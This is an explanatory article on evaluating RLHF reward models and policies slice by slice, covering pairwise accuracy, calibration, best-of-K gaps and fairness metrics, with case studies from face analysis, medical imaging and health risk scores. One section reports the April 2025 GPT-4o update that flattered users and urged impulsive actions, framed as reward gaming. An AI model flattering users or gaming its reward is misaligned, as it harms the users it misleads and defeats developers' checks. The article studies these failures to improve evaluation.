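# Disaggregated evaluation of reward models and the policies trained on them

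## What is disaggregated evaluation, and what can an average hide?

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a system's performance separately on different parts of the test data and reporting each result with its uncertainty, instead of giving only one average. In chatbot training, it applies to both the reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement, and the policy, the language model that developers train to produce responses the reward model scores highly. Developers usually sum up a reward model's quality in one average accuracy, which can look excellent even when the reward model is wrong on most of the examples in a small part of the data.

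### From preference pairs to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) connects the two models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book he was still revising in September 2026, describes RLHF as now one part of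 a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

The data consist of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one of which is labelled as preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

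A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences, taken together, as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to every response to a Spanish prompt would not change the fit. So if English prompts had a higher average score than Spanish ones, an evaluator could conclude nothing from that alone. The fit is also an average over pairs, so a kind of prompt that supplies 2% of the pairs supplies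 2% of the terms in the sum.

The policy's training has a similar form. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the average runs over prompts and the policy's responses to them, the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the preference pairs directly. It rests on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it inherits the same dependence on whose preferences, and which prompts, fill the dataset.

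The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. *RewardBench* (2024) uses this measure, and guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. For most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A score of 60% is therefore much further above chance on *RewardBench 2* than on *RewardBench*.

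### Slices, groups and the roles people play

A slice is any part of the evaluation data that a stated rule picks out, such as all prompts in Spanish or all prompts about mathematics. A group is a slice defined by people. Its rule must specify which people and in what role, because people can have any of three roles in a preference pair.

In an invented example, a retired nurse in Lagos asks for a short speech for her Polish neighbour's birthday, and a 25-year-old contractor in Manila picks the better of two drafts. The nurse is the writer, the contractor is the judge, and the neighbour is the subject. This pair counts as "young" if an evaluator groups pairs by the judge's age, but "old" if the evaluator groups them by the writer's age. High accuracy on pairs that young contractors judged is therefore no evidence of accuracy on prompts that older people write.

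Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors supplied the preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers. They also asked contractors who had produced no training data to compare outputs, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. This comparison tested whether the result held for other judges, but not whether the model serves some customers worse than others.

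A gap can also arise differently for prompt writers, people described in the text, and judges. The writer's background may show in the wording of the prompt, and the person described appears in the text, so both can reach the reward model as input. The judge's background usually reaches it only through the label. Suppose 70 of 100 judges prefer one response and the other 30, all from a second group, prefer the other. The best Bradley-Terry fit scores the first response ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, points higher. The reward model then agrees with 70% of the judgements overall but with none of the second group's, and collecting more judgements in the same proportions would not change this.

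Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on two of these roles. To test the judging role, Elle had the models score the answer options to 493 survey questions and compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups in Pew Research Center surveys. The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). For people described in the text, Elle used questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether a Muslim or a Christian probably planted a bomb when the text gives no evidence either way. The biases on these questions differed between reward models. Survey respondents are only a stand-in for the people who label preference pairs, but the contrast suggests that a reward model's result in one role poorly predicts its result in the other.

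*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people in a picture predicted the score an image reward model gave it, though the score was supposed to reflect image quality. Some of the evidence comes from sets of pictures that were meant to vary only such attributes but often also varied earrings, facial hair or the background. Even if the sets had varied nothing else, the result would concern the people depicted, and could not show whether the reward model serves everyone who types prompts equally well.

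Many useful slices don't depend on personal attributes. Evaluators can also group data by type of task, or by a feature of the input such as its length, its topic or whether it contains computer code. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 judgements by the topic of the prompt. The judgements came from LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Software development and AI made up about 30% of the prompts, and the ranking of the chatbots changed from topic to topic.

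It is easy to confuse a slice of text with a group of people. Many people whose first language is Swahili write to chatbots in English, for example, so a slice of prompts in Swahili misses those prompts. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, accept observable properties as slices in their own right but warn against treating them as reliable signs of race or gender, since a guess based on them may be wrong and people may object to the label.

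### The arithmetic of an average

Divide n preference pairs into slices that do not overlap and that together cover all the data. If slice k contains n_k pairs and the reward model gets a share A_k of them right, it gets n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + … pairs right in all. Dividing by n gives the overall accuracy:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …, where w_k = n_k / n is the slice's share of the data

If a reward model is 40% accurate on a slice containing 2% of the pairs and 92% accurate on everything else, its average accuracy is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 92% = 90.96%, or about 91%. The average would be 92% if the slice were as good as the rest, so the failure lowers it by only about one point. Yet 40% is worse than guessing. The reward model scores the rejected response higher more often than not in this slice, so training would tend to push the policy towards answers that people had turned down.

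A share of 2% is realistic. When contractors sorted the InstructGPT prompts by use, 45.6% were for "generation" and only 1.9% were for extracting information from a text.

By the same identity, a reward model with 91% accuracy could be wrong on every pair in any slice that makes up 9% of the data or less. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that is right on all 90 cases from group A and wrong on all 10 from group B, which has an accuracy of 90%. Comparing averages can also lead to the wrong choice between models. Suppose an old reward model scores 92% on both parts of the example above, and a new one scores 94% on the large part and 40% on the small one. The new model has the higher average, at 92.9% compared with 92%.

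Changing the weights in an average changes the overall score but can still leave a weak result hidden. Malik and colleagues give their six task domains equal weight, regardless of size. Their best-scoring reward model got 84.1 overall, with 98.4 for recognising on-topic answers but only 66.3 for judging whether a text obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Weighted by the number of prompts, the same six scores would average about 88.7 (treating the one domain with a composite score like the others), because the precise-instruction domain holds only 160 of the 1,865 prompts. Both averages are legitimate, but a reader could not recover the 66.3 from either.

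*MixDPO* (2026) reports the same problem for groups of judges. It sorted the annotators of two preference datasets by education and measured how strongly a DPO-trained language model favoured the responses that each group had preferred. Results for the less common education levels tended to fall below both the average that weights every comparison equally and the average that weights every education level equally. Equal weights for each slice help when there are five slices, but with fifty, each slice contributes only 2% of the average, so disaggregated evaluation reports each slice's result separately.

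The result for each slice is an estimate from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when the true values are equal. In a test set of 2,000 pairs, a 2% slice contains 40. If the reward model gets 16 of them right, its accuracy is 40%, with an interval from roughly 25% to 55%. The difference from the other slice's 92% is clearly significant, but the interval includes 50%, so the model might do no worse than guessing on this slice.

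Sample sizes shrink even faster for intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) started with 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80.

### Where the practice comes from

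Disaggregated evaluation is older than language models. The US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998, and face recognition researchers were comparing results by pose and lighting in the early 2000s. Herlihy and colleagues credit the term "disaggregated evaluation" to Barocas and colleagues, but it was already a keyword in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which was presented at a conference in January 2019. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with every model, giving results for single attributes and their combinations, with confidence intervals where possible. They also asked for results by equipment and environment, such as camera type or lighting.

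Barocas and colleagues added an account of the decisions behind such a study: its purpose, who conducts it and for which groups, when and where, on which part of the system, and with which measures and statistics. They argue that testing a whole system makes it easier to find the disparities that will harm people, while testing a component makes it easier to find the cause. This choice matters a good deal for RLHF, because users interact with the policy, while the reward model is a component of its training. Results for one do not necessarily apply to the other. Malik and colleagues trained policies with different reward models and found that a reward model's high benchmark score did not guarantee a good policy, and that performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different base models.

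Barocas and colleagues also distinguish confirmatory studies from exploratory ones. Confirmatory studies test a hypothesis stated in advance and account for other factors that could produce a performance gap. Exploratory studies look for gaps worth testing. They class most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

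## Where have good averages hidden severe failures?

Good averages hid four well-documented failures, each with a different cause: a group that was rare in the test data, a misleading cue that was usually present, a training target that meant different things for different groups, and a harm that no test measured. Each cause calls for a different check. For example, adding test examples from a neglected group can expose a failure hidden by the group's rarity, but it cannot correct a bad target. The first three cases, published in 2018 and 2019, come from face analysis and medicine. The fourth concerns ChatGPT in April 2025.

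### A group that was rare in the test data

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that labelled the face in a photograph as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were offering these services in spring 2017. On photographs of 1,270 people, their overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The researchers then worked out the error rate for each combination of skin type and gender:

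| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, and two of the services misclassified about one in three of them. A breakdown by skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people overall, but 0.7% on the men and 34.5% on the women.

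Buolamwini and Gebru chose these groups in advance, but existing test sets held too few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, had only 22 (4.4%), while 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. So they built a new benchmark from official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin types. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3%, or about 270 people. At an error rate of 34.7%, a sample of that size gives a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 40%, whereas a sample of 22 would give one from below 20% to about 55%.

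The average also depends on the mix of people tested. If each company's four error rates stayed the same but the people were in IJB-A's proportions, Microsoft's overall error rate would be about 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM's would be about 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

Photo quality could have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and showed both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else, so photo quality cannot explain the whole gap.

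The study could not establish what caused the errors, because the companies did not describe their training data. A shortage of relevant examples in that data is a plausible cause. Rarity in the test data explains why an average could miss the errors, but not why they occurred. Customers did not even have an average to go by, because none of the three companies' documentation gave results on existing gender benchmarks.

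### A misleading cue that was usually present

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Its AUC for one of them, pneumothorax (collapsed lung), was 0.87, close to the published result for the method. AUC is much like pairwise accuracy. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

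A radiologist then looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The dataset did not record drains, so a radiologist went through the pneumothorax images in the test set and labelled each one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. In other words, the network put an image with a collapsed lung below one without it 6% of the time if there was a drain, and 23% of the time if there was none. (Weighting the two AUCs by the number of cases gives 0.91, not 0.87, so the three figures may not all rest on the same comparison images.)

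The overall figure looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. A drain is easy to see, but it is there only because a doctor has already diagnosed the collapse. The network therefore did worst on untreated patients, who most needed it to work because an untreated collapse can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

A breakdown by age or sex would not have isolated this slice. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticises slicing by recorded attributes, still standard in medical imaging, because it misses failures tied to features that clinical records omit. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists traces of a particular hospital or scanner among the cues behind such failures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search, which grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal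 representation of them. In the high-error group, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The same method separated the known slices poorly on a different set of X-rays.

A reward model can rely on a misleading cue in the same way. Suppose people preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs. A reward model that scored responses only by word count would be 80% accurate overall but wrong on every one of the remaining pairs.

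The chest-drain failure also involved a minority of cases, but a model can do worse on a common subgroup than on a rare one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained another network to sort X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal, and it had an overall AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.98 on images that showed implanted hardware, which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. A radiologist's review found that only 60% of the degenerative cases had originally been labeled abnormal, so the network had learned from labels that were often wrong for this condition.

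### A target that meant different things for different groups

Labels can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The score was supposed to reflect a patient's health needs, but the algorithm had learned to predict medical costs. It did not use race as an input.

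The score remained a good predictor of costs when the researchers separated the results by race. Among patients with a median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call this property calibration, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. An evaluator who compared scores with costs separately for each race would have found almost nothing wrong.

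Obermeyer and colleagues found the failure by comparing the score with patients' health. They linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to diagnoses and laboratory results as well as insurance claims. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions is a crude measure of need, but blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

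This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that obstacles such as transport and work, distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors could all contribute. The same predicted cost therefore meant more illness in a Black patient than in a White one, and the better an algorithm predicted costs, the more closely it would reproduce this difference.

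To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the problem, since Black patients made up 19.2% of those who actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score level at the actual enrolment rates.

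Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data with different targets. The top 3% of patients ranked by predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the top 3% ranked by predicted chronic conditions. The difference in racial makeup was much larger, with Black patients making up 14.1% of the first group and 26.7% of the second. The manufacturer of the original algorithm confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

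In RLHF, training optimises a proxy reward, which an evaluator checks against a more trusted reference measure. Preference labels may mean different things for different groups, just as costs did. Suppose one group of users gives a thumbs-down whenever an answer is wrong, and another only when an answer is rude. A reward model could predict both groups' ratings equally well, and the second group would still get more wrong answers. Pairwise accuracy for each group would not reveal this, because the labels themselves differ in meaning. An evaluator would need a separate reference measure, such as an expert's check of the facts.

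### A harm that no test measured

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the update passed review.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

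An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. With weights of 0.7 for the primary signal and 0.3 for the ratings, the candid answer wins by 0.1 points (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, and training pushes the policy towards flattery. This would be reward gaming, in which a policy earns high reward through behaviour that the people whose preferences the reward represents would not endorse on reflection. OpenAI published neither its weights nor the separate effect of each change, so its account of the cause is plausible but outsiders cannot check it.

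Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared datasets for abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare versions of a product among real users, and the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

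The A/B tests were also a weak check on this change because their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had just begun to train the model on. If users rate flattering answers highly, a more flattering model earns more reward in training and also scores better on those ratings in the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

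OpenAI published no breakdown by user group and no figures for the offline evaluations or the A/B tests. The case shows that good averages can coexist with a harmful behaviour that nobody measured, but by itself it does not show that the update harmed one group more than another. Unequal harm is plausible, because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and OpenAI acknowledged possible risks involving mental health and emotional over-reliance. Experiments with simulated vulnerable users test this more directly.

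The tests did not measure sycophancy, so breaking their results into more slices would not have solved the problem. People can approve of conversations that harm them, so thumbs-up rates might have looked good in every age group and language. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. An evaluator could break down sycophancy results by user group or type of conversation. Deeply personal advice is one obvious slice to examine, and OpenAI said people were seeking it from ChatGPT more than they had a year earlier.

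## What should be measured in each slice?

For each slice, an evaluator of a reward model should report pairwise accuracy and calibration, and use a reference measure to check the responses the reward model picks from many candidates. Average reward matters mainly when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to filter training data. For a policy, the evaluator should report win rate, refusal rate, error rate and harm rate. No single measure is enough, because a model can do well on one and badly on another in the same slice.

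### Pairwise accuracy and calibration

Pairwise accuracy in slice k is

A_k = (number of pairs in slice k with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / n_k

where y⁺ is the response that people preferred, y⁻ is the other response and n_k, as before, is the slice's size. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts a tied score as an error. Ties matter most when a chatbot acts as the scorer. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 mark answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different marks, and 66.5% of comparisons between similar answers were ties. GPT-5 agreed with the dataset's reference scores on 67.6% of the untied pairs, but on only 55.2% when each tie counted as half a success. Two slices with different tie rates can therefore swap places depending on how the evaluator treats ties.

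Accuracy depends on which response scored higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer its higher-scoring response in each of 100 pairs, and they do in 70. Its accuracy is 70%, and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Halving every score would lower its predictions to 75%, reducing the overconfidence to 5 points without changing the rankings or the accuracy. The size of the score gap matters because the policy's training balances gains in reward against distance from the starting model. If the reward model exaggerates score gaps in one slice, training moves the policy further there than people's preferences justify.

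The usual summary of such errors is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator first turns each difference in score into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each pair then enters the data twice, once in each direction, because otherwise the first response would be the preferred one every time. Finally, the evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and calculates

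ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

A low expected calibration error (ECE) on the whole test set can hide errors that cancel out between slices. Suppose a reward model is 70% confident in its choice on many pairs, half of them in English and half in Spanish, and people agree with it 80% of the time in English and 60% in Spanish. People agree with it 70% of the time overall, which matches its confidence, but its confidence is off by 10 points in each language. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, make the same point with rain forecasts that are too high in one season and too low in another.

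Thies and colleagues also measured the calibration of reward models on *RewardBench 2*, using the probability that each of four responses is the best. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for recognising on-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest this may be because quality varies gradually in the first two domains, while a small slip can ruin an answer in the other two. High accuracy in a slice is therefore some evidence of good calibration there, but it cannot replace measuring calibration directly.

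Calibration is hard to measure in a small slice, which can look worse calibrated than a large one just because it has fewer pairs. Even if a model's 70% predictions were perfectly calibrated, the error in a bin of four pairs would average about 19 points by chance. By comparison, the reward models whose calibration *RewardUQ* examined in detail had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 10 points on *RewardBench*.

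### Best-of-K and the gap between proxy and reference

A reward model can do well on prepared pairs and still fail when a policy searches for high scores. Best-of-K sampling tests this without any further training. The policy writes K responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score. For each slice and each value of K, the evaluator then calculates two averages over the prompts:

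P(K) = average proxy reward of the response kept

Q(K) = average score of the same response on the reference measure

The two scores usually have different units, so the evaluator first divides each by its typical spread among responses to the same prompt. The proxy-reference gap is the extra gain that appears only in the proxy:

gap(K) = [P(K) − P(1)] − [Q(K) − Q(1)]

On average, the proxy score P(K) cannot fall as K grows, because the best of a larger sample scores at least as high. The reference measure Q(K) can rise, level off or fall. In an invented example, going from 1 response to 64 raises the proxy score by 2.4 units in both English and Swahili, while the reference measure rises by 1.0 in English and falls by 0.2 in Swahili. If Swahili made up 2% of the prompts and English the rest, the reference measure would still rise by about 0.98 overall.

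The gap can grow without reward gaming, because any imperfect score partly rewards luck. The response with the highest score therefore usually looks better than it is. A fall in Q(K) is much more worrying, because it means harder selection makes responses worse. The test is only as good as its reference measure, and it can't detect behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces but that reinforcement learning could amplify.

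Landesberg used a related measure for a fixed K:

recovery = (Q of the response chosen − Q of a random response) / (Q of the best response − Q of a random response)

Recovery is 0% for random choice and 100% for perfect choice. On 5,000 prompts with four responses each, GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole dataset, which many developers would take as a sign that it was suitable for the task.

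The correlation was misleading because differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's marks and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. GPT-5 could tell fairly well which prompts had received good answers in general, but this doesn't help anyone choose between four answers to one prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. An evaluator who correlates rewards with human ratings within a slice can be misled in the same way, since the slice still contains many prompts.

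In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 very easy pairs inflated both figures. Landesberg studied a chatbot acting as judge, not a trained reward model, and did not examine policy training. Recovery can also be unstable in slices where all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the reference scores can change the result a lot.

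### The dispute over average reward

The simplest measure to calculate is the average reward of the responses in a slice, because it requires no preference labels. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, based a definition of fairness on it. Many bias tests change a word such as "he" to "she" in a prompt and check whether the result changes. Song and colleagues object that different groups often ask different questions and rarely state which group they belong to. They therefore call a reward model fair if its average reward is nearly equal across groups whose prompts differ, provided that the true quality of the responses is equal:

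|average reward in group G − average reward in group H| ≤ ε, for every two groups G and H

To find responses of equal quality, they used abstracts from arXiv, a public archive of research papers. They grouped the papers' authors into eight fields: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. They collected 2,000 papers per field and excluded any paper listed in more than one. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the paper's real abstract served as the response.

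Song and colleagues scored the abstracts with eight reward models from the *RewardBench* leaderboard. For each model, they divided the largest gap between two fields by the model's average reward. They also ran an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between fields with the variation within them. The last column below shows the share of all variation in scores that lies between fields, calculated from the results of that analysis on the assumption that each model scored all 16,000 abstracts.

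| Reward model | *RewardBench* rank | Largest gap, relative to average reward | Variation between fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1 | 12.49% | 16% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2 | 9.78% | 3% |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 8 | 82.09% | 6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 12 | −111.52% | 9% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 16 | 39.53% | 6% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | 19 | 262.89% | 14% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 110.63% | 11% |
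| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87.46% | 18% |

In all eight models, at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields showed statistically significant differences. Song and colleagues concluded that every model was unfair. They also concluded that the best reward models were the fairest, because the two at the top of the leaderboard had the smallest relative gaps.

The second conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If two groups have average rewards of 1 and 3, the gap is 100% of the overall average. Adding 8 points to every score makes the averages 9 and 11, and the gap falls to 20%, although the model ranks every response as before. One figure in the table is negative because that model's average reward is below zero. The share of variation between fields doesn't depend on the choice of zero, and on that measure Nemotron, the top model on the leaderboard, has the second-largest differences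 of the eight models.

The first conclusion faces a more basic objection, which follows from the Bradley-Terry formula's reliance on differences in score. Let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then c(x) cancels out of every comparison:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The two reward models therefore have the same predicted preferences, training loss, pairwise accuracy and calibration, and make the same best-of-K choices. They also have the same ideal policy, because the average of c(x) is the same whatever the policy writes. In the arXiv test, each prompt belongs to one field, so c(x) could be minus the average reward for that field. This would remove every gap in average reward between fields without correcting any preference error. Differences in average reward therefore don't show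 whether a reward model makes preference errors.

The arXiv data cannot show which of these is the case, because each prompt has only one response and there is nothing to rank. The test also assumes that abstracts are equally good in all fields. Serious defects are unlikely because experts wrote the abstracts, but a mathematician's two-line abstract and a biologist's full paragraph may not be equally good answers to the prompt.

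The strongest reason to care about score levels anyway, given in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), is that developers also use reward models to filter training data, which means comparing responses to different prompts. Suppose two slices are equally large and equally good, and scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average score is one point lower in the second. A filter that keeps the top 30% overall would keep about 46% of the first slice and 14% of the second. A language model would then be trained on far fewer examples from the second slice, even if the reward model ranked the responses to every prompt perfectly.

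Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether these levels carry useful information. They took 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, each response with a human rating of helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that each of six reward models scored highest. The kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then estimated each prompt's general score level from separately generated responses and subtracted it from the scores. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but replaced 23% to 50% of the kept responses, and the average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

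They found the same conflict when they trained reward models themselves. A version that learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1%) than one that also learned each prompt's average rating (75.3%). But the responses it selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower, so a developer who relied on pairwise accuracy would have chosen the worse filter.

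However, score levels can also vary where people see no difference. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, while human ratings barely varied between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also did not compare groups of people, and a preliminary experiment found no benefit from training a language model on the better-filtered data.

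A gap in average reward therefore doesn't matter when a developer uses the scores only to rank responses to the same prompt, but it can matter when they use the scores for filtering. In that case, the evaluator should compare each slice's average reward with its average human rating, and report what share of the slice the filter keeps. The comparison is especially informative for reward models trained on ratings, such as ArmoRM, because their training penalises scores that are consistently too high or too low.

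### Comparing agreement with people instead

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, define fairness by how well the reward model matches human preferences in each group. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the response people actually preferred. Each of their three definitions limits the largest difference between any two groups:

- **Demographic parity** compares the average of p in each group.
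- **Equalized odds** makes the same comparison separately for the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness** compares groups only among pairs that share some attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in an educational chatbot. Despite the name, it doesn't involve imagining the same person in a different group.

All three use only differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so adding c(x) cannot create or remove a gap. They are therefore better than average reward for finding preference errors. They still differ from pairwise accuracy, because p also reflects confidence. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair from group A correctly with p = 0.6. In group B, it ranks two-thirds of the pairs correctly with p = 0.8 and the rest wrongly with p = 0.2. The average is 0.6 in both groups, so demographic parity holds,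 but accuracy is 100% in group A and 67% in group B.

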